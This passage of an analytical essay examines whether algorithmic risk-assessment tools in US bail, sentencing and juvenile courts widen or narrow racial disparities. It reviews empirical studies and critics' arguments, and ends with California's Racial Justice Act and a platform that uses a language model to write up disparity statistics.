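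The tool most clearly disadvantaged young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. After Virginia adopted the tool, the likelihood of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. Judges' reluctance to follow the tool therefore protected young defendants, who had higher scores, but in the courts that responded most to the tool, judges' discretion worked against Black defendants.

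After Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. This was surprising because a high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum sentence, while a low score had no formal effect. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made judges more willing to be lenient, since they could cite the score in their defense if the person committed another crime.

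### When judges override the tool

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Overrides can create or widen a racial gap even if the tool and its scores stay the same. Suppose a tool recommends probation for 50 of 100 Black defendants and 60 of 100 white defendants. Judges accept 40% of the recommendations for Black defendants and 50% of those for white defendants, so 20 Black and 30 white defendants get probation. If judges had accepted 50% for both groups, 25 Black defendants would have gotten probation. Half of the gap of 10 therefore comes from the scores and half from the higher override rate for Black defendants.

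Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarizes a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to the summary, the tool's recommendation made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges rejected the recommendation more often when the low-risk person was Black. Similar Black offenders were 6% less likely to get an alternative punishment, and their jail terms were a month longer on average.

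These results fit with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change in incarceration. The Tulane figures cover people who got a recommendation, and harsher sentences for others may have offset that leniency.

Ho also argues that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of low-risk people reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with 26% when the judge locked them up anyway. Being locked up may have made some of them more likely to reoffend. But the judges may also have noticed warning signs that the worksheet missed, and this group would then have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

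The same uncertainty applies to racial gaps in overrides, because a judge who rejects a recommendation may be acting on prejudice or on real information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, which suggests that discretion helps in some courtrooms and does harm in others. Some of the judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The less accurate judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

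People other than judges also override tools. A study of 56,913 cases in Florida's juvenile courts found that Black youths were more likely than white youths to get a harsher outcome than the state's guidelines recommended, while Hispanic youths were not. A small study in Louisiana suggested instead that overrides may have kept some Black youths out of further trouble with the law. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) observed the pretrial officers who fill in the forms and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. She concludes that pretrial tools are unlikely to guarantee racial equity in the long run.

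### Two decades of federal recommendations

The most encouraging trend comes from the federal courts, where pretrial officers advise judges on whether to detain a defendant. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* examined this advice in more than 650,000 cases and found that the racial disparity in recommendations for detention fell by 75% from 2004 to 2024. The disparity dropped significantly once the federal tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment, was in full use in 2011, and the drop lasted.

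The timing is good evidence that the tool helped, but the 75% figure is not an estimate of its effect, because it covers the whole period, including seven years before full adoption, and the study had no comparison group of similar officers working without the tool. The study also measures officers' recommendations, not judges' decisions. Judges who often reject advice to release Black defendants could undo much of the improvement.

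### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Random assignment deals with most of these problems because it makes cases with and without a score alike on average. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial with the Public Safety Assessment. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues report on cases from the trial's first 12 months, each followed for a year. The judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. She could release the defendant on a signed promise to return, require bail of less than $1,000, or require bail of $1,000 or more. She released about three-quarters of defendants on a signed promise.

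The score made little difference. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges made about the same mistakes with the score as without it, for both sexes and across racial groups. The decisions matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time, but that is a poor measure of influence because the judge would often have made the same choice without it. A later analysis of the trial found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by imposing money bail on people who did not need it.

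The trial found no racial effect, but its analysis covered only 1,891 cases and could have missed a change that would matter a great deal across a state. If half of the defendants were white, the margin of error for a change in the racial gap in signed promises would be roughly 8 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the entire gap in release in New York.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object instead to the trial's design, in which a single judge saw the score in every other case. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that she gets only half the time, or apply what she has learned from it to the cases without one. Either habit would shrink the difference between the two sets of decisions, so the trial would understate the effect of using the tool for everyone. A better trial would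 involve many judges and vary how often each of them saw the score.

### What 21 studies found

Lawson and colleagues searched for every study up to July 2023 on how a risk-assessment tool affected racial disparities in real decisions. They found 21 articles on 13 tools. All the articles were from the United States, and 16 were about pretrial decisions. Ten found no added disparity, eight found a reduction and three found an increase. In one of those three, from Kansas, white people got longer probation sentences than Black people with similarly low scores. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a summary by two of the reviewers, tells officials that there is more and stronger evidence for using the tools to reduce disparities than against it.

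That advice leans heavily on the eight reductions, and the review's own descriptions of them are less impressive than the count.

| Setting | Cases | What happened to the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, bail | 143,092 | Narrowed |
| Oregon, juvenile detention | 18,788 | Narrowed |
| Minnesota, prison programmes | 9,529 | Would have narrowed, in a simulation |
| Pennsylvania, juvenile detention | 2,098 | Detention fell by similar amounts for both groups |
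| Kentucky, bail (Albright) | 383,080 | Both groups gained, white defendants more |
| Pretrial release, simulation | 28,188 | Both groups would gain, white defendants more |
| Ohio, bail | 588 | Unknown, because there was no white comparison group |
| Louisiana, juvenile detention | 202 | Unknown, because there was no white comparison group |

Only the first two describe a real gap that narrowed. Albright's study of Kentucky is among the reductions because more Black defendants avoided money bail. Stevenson's study of the same state had much the same result but is among the ten that found no added disparity. In both studies, Black defendants fared better than before, but the gap did not narrow.

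The reviewers rated six of the 21 studies as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. Six studies looked only at decisions made after a court had adopted a tool, so they could show that a disparity existed but not that the tool had changed it. Many studies did not report how much the racial groups differed in record or charge, and in some places officials had not scored everyone they should have. The two studies that found harm to Black defendants, in Kentucky and Virginia, were both rated weak. The Dane County trial was also rated weak, which shows the limits of such ratings, because random assignment rules out more rival explanations than a before-and-after comparison does.

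The best single result in favour of the tools is probably the Texas one, which the reviewers rated as strong. Before courts there adopted a tool, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 40% more likely than white defendants to stay in jail until trial, and the gap shrank afterwards. The best-known results against the tools come from Virginia's most responsive courts, which are a minority of the state's courts. Across Virginia as a whole, the gap did not detectably change.

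Work published since the review's search ended has not settled the matter. The federal trend adds to the case that tools can reduce disparities, and the Tulane study strengthens the concern about how judges respond to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude from the literature that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but in Kentucky and Virginia the effect on racial gaps depended a good deal on which judges used the scores and for which defendants.

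## Whether measured disparity captures racism

Some critics of risk-assessment tools would not be reassured by a study that found no racial gap in scores, errors or detention, because they think the usual measures miss the racism that led researchers to study the tools. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A measure of racial disparity takes the recorded inputs and outcomes as given.
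2. Police, courts and prisons with a racist history produced those records.
3. Equalizing the measure leaves these institutions as they were, and may make them look more legitimate.
4. The measure therefore misses the racism that prompted the study.

### Taking the records as given

Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that much research on fair algorithms treats arrest data as fixed attributes of individuals, when the data describe how police deal with different groups. To calculate a false positive rate, for example, researchers count everyone without a new arrest as safe to release, and they don't account for why the others were arrested.

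Law professor Jessica Eaglin argues in *Racializing Algorithms* that legal scholars also take race as given. Those who want to repair the tools and those who want to abolish them both ask what algorithms do to Black people, as if race existed before the law acted on it. In her view, the law helps produce race. Reformers often say that judges will never overcome their prejudices without help from a machine. Eaglin thinks this belief makes racism look like a fact of nature and turns a political question about prisons into a technical one.

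Movva's complaint fairly describes common practice, but it does not apply to all measurement, because researchers do not have to take the records as given. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how many hidden offences would overturn a finding about COMPAS, and Zilka and colleagues compared people on simulated crimes as well as recorded arrests.

Eaglin's argument is harder to answer in this way, because any count of disparities needs racial categories. It is also harder to apply, because Eaglin deliberately offers no repair in *Racializing Algorithms* for the tools or the law around them, and a defendant who wants to prove that prosecutors charge Black people more harshly still has to sort people by race.

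### Records with a history

*The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a tool might rate Black defendants as riskier. One, which Green calls human bias, is that over-policing makes the data overstate Black people's reoffending. The other, population inequity, is that the data are accurate and Black people are more likely to reoffend because of segregation, underfunded schools and the war on drugs. Correcting the arrest data would address only human bias.

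Green asks readers to imagine a tool that predicts perfectly. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants would commit a new crime, and the tool identifies exactly those people. Its error rates would be equal for both groups, and it would be calibrated. Judges who followed it would still jail 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants. Green concludes that using such a tool would punish Black people for having lived in conditions that produce crime.

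This is a strong argument against relying on error rates, but not against measuring disparity in general, since counting the high-risk labels would reveal the gap between 40 and 30. It also counts against Green's own reading of the COMPAS dispute. He treats calibration as formal equality (the same treatment for similar people) and equal error rates as substantive equality (similar outcomes for groups). On this reading, the impossibility theorems prove that the two kinds of equality conflict in an unequal society. But his perfect tool has equal error rates, and its outcomes are still unequal.

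Ruha Benjamin's "New Jim Code" extends this history to the people who design technology. Watson-Daniels summarizes Benjamin's book as covering technologies that intensify racial hierarchies, that ignore them, or that widen the disparities their makers promise to reduce.

However, a racist history doesn't establish how accurate a particular record is today. Victims' descriptions of robbers roughly match the people police arrest for robbery, while drug arrests are a poor match for drug use. Berk and Elzarka point out that 911 calls largely determine where police go in big cities, and that residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods make more of these calls. That may explain much of the police presence in those neighbourhoods, but not all enforcement. Downtown Seattle's share of the city's drug arrests was more than twice its share of the city's drug calls.

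The history is therefore a good reason to check each kind of record separately. Green could accept this, because the charge of population inequity concerns accurate records. Better data will not answer the moral question of what courts should do when a record accurately reflects a risk that injustice produced.

### Reform and legitimacy

Green's main precedent for a fair procedure that made things worse is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Congress was concerned about racial disparities in sentencing, so it bound federal judges to guidelines. The guidelines moved power from judges to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities grew. He sees a similar danger in bail reform. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court first approved detaining people before trial because they were considered dangerous, over a dissent that called the practice incompatible with fundamental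 rights. Reformers who promote risk scores now present the same practice as modern and smart.

Officials can also change a tool when they dislike its results. After several people released on gun charges in New Jersey were rearrested, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its tool to recommend detention in every case.

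These examples show that an institution can defeat a reform. The separate claim about legitimacy is that people will accept jail more readily when a tool that looks fair recommends it. Green gives reasons to expect this but does not measure it, and some events suggest the opposite. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), describes how more than a hundred civil rights organizations publicly opposed pretrial tools in 2018, and local groups in Pennsylvania stalled a sentencing tool that state law required. Campaigners in both cases objected to racial disparities, so talk of disparity seems to have damaged the tools' standing.

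A tool that passes its fairness tests could make people more willing to accept detention decisions and weaken the pressure for reform. Berk and Elzarka openly sought acceptance. They set out to build a "politically acceptable" tool, and adjusted it to answer charges of racial bias whether or not the charges were true. Researchers could test the effect by showing people the same detention decision with and without a note that the tool had passed a fairness audit. They could also check whether counties that adopt a tool later pass fewer reforms than similar counties without one.

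Even if the first three steps were correct, the conclusion would be too strong. A disparity can result from racism even when measuring it doesn't reveal the cause, just as a fever can result from an infection that a thermometer can't identify. Reporting only the number leaves out most of what critics care about, but without measuring the disparity there is no way to tell whether anything has changed.

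### Color-blind racism

Watson-Daniels draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva to explain how fairness research loses its original concern. His book *Racism Without Racists* describes color-blind racism, an ideology that makes racial inequality seem reasonable while appearing neutral about race. Nobody has to intend harm for it to work. Bonilla-Silva identifies four frames, or standard ways of arguing.

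| Frame | How the argument works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract liberalism | Applies ideals such as equal opportunity without their history | Calling help for an excluded group "preferential treatment" |
| Naturalization | Presents inequality as something that just happens | Saying people naturally live near others like themselves, with no mention of housing discrimination |
| Cultural racism | Blames inequality on a group's culture | Explaining a group's poverty by its supposed values |
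| Minimization of racism | Grants that discrimination exists but treats it as minor | Saying race no longer has much effect on people's lives |

Watson-Daniels sees abstract liberalism in the common assumption that equal performance across groups is a neutral standard of fairness. She also says that researchers start by asking how to measure an algorithm's racial disparities and end up debating whether it is legal or fair to consider race at all. She expects the same to happen in medicine, where researchers may go from asking whether an algorithm discriminates against Black patients to asking whether a race-aware one is unfair to white patients.

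Black feminists and legal scholars developed the idea of "intersectionality" to describe how overlapping systems of oppression affect people such as Black women, whose experience did not fit legal precedents about Black men or white women. The philosopher Youjin Kong found that fairness researchers mostly took it to mean equal results for every combination of race and gender. They then had to work out whether a computer could check so many subgroups, and they no longer addressed the systems of oppression.

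Northpointe's reply to ProPublica comes close to naturalization. In a passage that Green quotes, the company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups that "happen to have different distributions of scores". The wording suggests that nobody caused the difference. But the mathematics behind the claim is sound, as Chouldechova's identity shows. A frame can draw attention away from a cause without stating anything false, so a paper that uses one may still be correct.

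Watson-Daniels also criticizes replacing the word "racism" with "bias". She accepts "bias" in research that covers several kinds of prejudice, but thinks researchers concerned only with racism should say so. In her view, the neutral word hides the purpose of their work and weakens its connection to scholarship on race.

She supports this reading with examples rather than a count, and one prominent case does not fit it well. ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias*, published at the start of the COMPAS debate, had "bias" in its title and was openly about race. "Bias" also has technical meanings that "racism" cannot convey. Label bias, for instance, can make either group's scores too high.

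A better test would track the wording of papers whose only stated motive is racial injustice. If those papers came to use "bias" instead of "racism" while similar papers about gender kept using "sexism", the habit of generalizing could not explain the change. Researchers would then have to show that the wording matters, perhaps by checking whether papers that use "bias" discuss policing and housing less often. The same change in papers about gender or disability would count against her account.

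Most of the fairness papers that Abdu and colleagues reviewed never named specific racial groups. Watson-Daniels would predict this, but it is equally consistent with computer scientists' habit of turning most subjects into symbols. Her account also needs a limit, because if silence about race and open debate about using race both count as signs of color-blind racism, it is hard to imagine a paper that would count as evidence against it.

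### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson attributes the problem to prediction itself. Anyone who predicts assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast will show them being arrested more often in the future, whether a formula or a judge makes it. She compares the formula to a precise mirror and the judge to a cloudy one.

Calibrated risk scores reproduce differences in arrest rates between groups. If 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are arrested again, calibrated scores must average 40% and 30%, whether a judge or a tool assigns them. This result doesn't apply to inaccurate predictions. A judge who guessed 35% for everyone would remove the gap, but the guess would give no information about any particular defendant. The result also doesn't determine how many people go to jail, since a judge can release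 people with any score.

Mayson therefore rejects the three most popular remedies: removing inputs linked to race, adjusting scores until the groups match, and returning to judges' intuition. Equalizing false positive rates might require a tool to label white defendants high risk at a 15% chance of arrest but Black defendants only at 25%. A white defendant and a Black defendant with the same 20% chance would then get different labels. Returning to intuition would not help because judges also rely on criminal records, may add their own prejudices, and cannot be inspected like a formula.

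Mayson concedes that the evidence that the tools are more accurate than judges is not conclusive. Courts that adopt a tool also keep the judge, so the choice is rarely between the two. She warns that combining the tool's predictions with the judge's is likely to compound the disparities, although studies of real decisions suggest that this varies considerably from court to court.

Mayson thinks the right response to a gap depends on its source. In 2017, the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for every offence category except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. Where policing has distorted the figures and nobody can reliably correct them, she thinks courts should stop predicting that outcome. This would rule out tools that predict any arrest at all.

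Where the data fairly represent serious crime, she would keep the prediction and change the response. She argues that being high-risk does not make a person blameworthy, so a high score cannot justify punishment, and the usual response could be support instead of restraint. If a high score led to a job programme instead of jail, a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would matter much less.

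Some evidence indicates that support can reduce crime. Mayson cites an estimate that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents lower a city's murder rate by 9% and its violent crime rate by 6%. But this estimate is for whole cities, and she acknowledges that there is very little evidence about what lowers one person's risk. Support from a court may also come with conditions, and a person who breaks them can end up back in jail.

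Mayson also suggests using algorithms to diagnose problems in the criminal justice system. Some developers have found that prior arrests and misdemeanor convictions predict future risk less well for Black people than for others, which suggests that police and prosecutors had been quicker to act against Black people. Finding no such difference would not show equal treatment, because prior arrests can predict new arrests equally well for everyone even where police arrest Black people more readily.

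### Current practice as the comparison

Berk and Elzarka think critics are wrong to compare tools with an ideal, because "the benchmark is current practice". Their paper reproduces a poster from a rally against an earlier tool. They say the tool did not use postcodes and had justified lighter probation supervision for low-risk people, who were disproportionately Black.

For a county deciding whether to adopt a tool, this is the right place to start. But it requires measuring current practice, and their own comparison shows how easily that can go wrong. In their data, which covers only people judges had released, 43% had a new arrest. When the tool predicted no arrest for a white defendant, it was wrong 32% of the time, which they present as an improvement of about a quarter on current practice. But the tool made that prediction for 54% of white defendants, so judges would have had to jail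 the other 46% to get the lower rate.

A tool can also be compared with other reforms, not just with current practice. Green calls the choice between adopting a tool and doing nothing a false one. Suppose a county jails 400 of every 1,000 defendants, a tool would cut this to 350, and a rule against jailing people for minor charges would cut it to 250. The tool would improve on current practice but jail 100 more people per 1,000 than the rule. Berk and Elzarka reply that rejecting all tools might have some merit if anyone knew which structural reforms would work and could carry them out quickly. That is a reasonable response to proposals to remake the whole system, but a less reasonable one to a rule that a county could adopt next month.

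### Costs and benefits to a racial group

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) proposes judging tools by whether they deepen racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups in society. His test is whether a policy does a minority group more harm than good. That harm includes effects on people who have no contact with the courts. About one in four Black children experiences a parent's incarceration, and Huq cites research linking parental incarceration to a 49% increase in infant mortality among Black families, with no such increase among white families.

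The test can be written as a rule for a single decision. Let *p* be the chance that a person will commit a crime if released, *h* the harm of that crime, *c* the direct cost of jailing the person and *s* the cost to family and neighbours. Jail does more good than harm only if *ph* is greater than *c* + *s*, so the cut-off for *p* is

(*c* + *s*) / *h*

Huq argues that *s* is larger for Black defendants because their families have less money to cope with the shock and because each arrest reinforces the association of Black people with crime. The costs in the table are hypothetical.

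| | Minor offence | Serious violence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of the crime (*h*) | 20 | 200 |
| Direct cost of jail (*c*) | 4 | 4 |
| Cost to others, Black defendant (*s*) | 2 | 2 |
| Cost to others, white defendant (*s*) | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off for Black defendants | 30% | 3% |
| Cut-off for white defendants | 25% | 2.5% |

The cut-offs differ by five percentage points for the minor offence but only half a point for serious violence. Huq would therefore use the same cut-off for all defendants accused of serious crimes, and a higher one for Black defendants accused of minor crimes.

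He gives no special weight to false positives because an official cannot know in advance who they are, and because a jailed parent is missing from home whether or not the prediction was right. This is a sound criticism of ProPublica's measure if the concern is racial hierarchy, but it is less convincing if the concern is fairness to the jailed person, who may get little comfort from a benefit to the neighbourhood.

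Huq's test addresses the concern about mass incarceration more directly than error rates do, but it is much harder to carry out. Huq says that data on costs are scarce even for familiar practices such as street stops and bail denials, and that existing tools estimate the benefits of jail without its costs. He also assumes that most victims are the same race as the offender, and therefore that the benefits of preventing crime stay within the group. Label bias remains a problem because the chance *p* usually comes from arrests. A cut-off that depends on race would also face strict scrutiny in court.

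Huq's test can also favour harsher treatment of Black people. He thinks the Black officials in James Forman Jr.'s account were wrong to believe that tough enforcement would save their communities. But he grants that if they had been right, his test would have justified a lower cut-off for Black people than for white people.

### Testing what lowers risk

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) favor finding out what reduces crime over forecasting who will commit it. They argue that regression, the method behind most tools, is poorly suited to identifying what reduces crime because it finds factors that correlate with rearrest, whether or not they cause it.

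In an example from the researchers Seth Prins and Adam Reich, heavy policing causes both rearrests and resentment of the police. Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size. In the heavily policed one, 80% of people resent the police and 50% are rearrested. In the other, the figures are 30% and 20%. Within each neighbourhood, resentful people are no more likely than others to be rearrested. But across the two combined, the rearrest rate is 42% for resentful people and 27% for everyone else. A risk-assessment tool would add points for "antisocial attitudes", and a court might order a course to change them, but the course would not prevent any arrests.

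A predictive tool can also miss a cause that nearly everyone in the data shares. If almost all defendants grew up poor, poverty cannot help the tool distinguish between them, even if it is a main reason they are in court.

Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes and then testing them, ideally by assigning people at random to different programmes. They describe a trial in Philadelphia in which low-risk people under light supervision did better than those under intensive supervision. Randomized trials are rare, making up only 16% of the programme evaluations in one large survey of American criminal justice. Lawyers have been slow to accept them, and some people object to withholding help from a vulnerable control group.

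A good trial can show that a programme lowers rearrests on average among participants, but not that they committed fewer crimes. A programme that moved people to a lightly policed suburb, for example, could reduce their arrests without changing their behaviour. Researchers also can't randomly assign a century of segregation, but they can randomize what institutions do, such as where patrols go, and the result is evidence about the institution itself.

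A successful intervention can also make a tool's predictions inaccurate. Green notes that after courts began texting defendants reminders of their hearings, tools trained on older data overestimated how many would fail to appear.

### Predicting what officials do

Green suggests applying risk assessment to the people and institutions that run the criminal justice system. For example, a court could estimate how likely each judge is to jail a defendant whom most colleagues on the same shift would release. Mayson mentions a project that used records of financial wrongdoing since 1964 to forecast crime. The senior financiers who commit most large financial crimes are disproportionately white men, so the racial pattern of a forecast depends heavily on which crimes its makers choose.

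Judges are in one respect easier to study than defendants, because courts record every order to jail someone, whereas arrest records miss most crimes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used such court records to compare New York judges' past decisions, but did not forecast new ones. It is harder to establish whether a judge's decision was wrong, because that depends on what the defendant would have done if released.

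Label bias also affects tools that assess police officers. A department's misconduct files depend on who complains and whom investigators believe, and people who distrust the police may not complain. An officer who mistreats them could look safer than one who is rude to suburban drivers who feel confident complaining.

Scoring officials could also repeat the mistake Green finds in risk assessment of treating discrimination as a matter of biased individuals. If nearly nine in ten judges favour white defendants, as in New York, a list of the worst judges is of limited use. Scores for whole courthouses or police departments would fit structural racism better, but there are fewer courthouses and departments to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

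### California's Racial Justice Act

Statistics about officials' decisions can also help individual defendants, if the law allows such evidence to count. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer presented statistical evidence that the state imposed the death penalty disproportionately on Black defendants in cases with white victims. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his case had acted with discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell noted that McCleskey's claim extended to every actor in the process, from the prosecutor to the state itself.

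California rejected that rule in its Racial Justice Act of 2020. According to Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, defendants can use statistics under the Act to show that prosecutors in their county sought more severe charges against them than against people in similar situations, or that courts imposed more severe sentences on them. They must first present facts that indicate a substantial likelihood of a violation, and can then ask prosecutors for data before a hearing. A later law extended the Act to people already convicted.

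Komarla founded Redo.io, a free platform with 95,000 California prison records, to help lawyers prepare these claims. A lawyer chooses the county, the offence and what counts as a similar case, and the platform compares racial groups. If 30 of 100 Black prisoners and 15 of 100 white prisoners with similar robbery convictions received extra time for using a gun, the relative risk would be 2 (30% divided by 15%), and the odds ratio would be (30 × 85) / (70 × 15), or about 2.4. The chi-square statistic, which tests whether chance could easily produce such a gap, would be 6.5, above the usual threshold of 3.84.

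In a smaller county with 20 people in each group and the same percentages, the chi-square statistic would be only 1.3. Courts there could treat people just as unequally without producing statistically significant evidence. Similarly, in one of Komarla's examples, the odds ratio for property crimes was 1.89 for Mexican compared with white prisoners, but the margin of error ran from 0.78 to 4.55, so the data are consistent with both a large gap and no gap. The Act refers to a "significant difference", and courts have not settled whether this means statistical significance.

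The platform calculates the statistics with ordinary code, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes them up. Human graders gave the reports an average of 0.76 out of 1, with low marks for explaining sample sizes. The reports earned a perfect score for attributing disparities to systemic factors rather than inherent criminality. But Komarla had instructed the model to do this, and the statistics alone cannot establish the cause. A lawyer can adjust for prior convictions, for example, but these may reflect both earlier conduct and earlier discrimination.

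The Act partly addresses the complaint that measuring disparity changes nothing, since a successful claim can change a conviction or sentence without proof of anyone's intent. But a state committee reported in 2025 that it had found only three cases in which a trial court decided a statistical claim on its merits after a hearing. Two failed because the courts rejected the expert's methods and faulted the defence for giving no examples of people charged differently for similar conduct. Komarla's prison records would be of limited help in finding such examples, because they leave out anyone whose lighter charge kept them out of prison.
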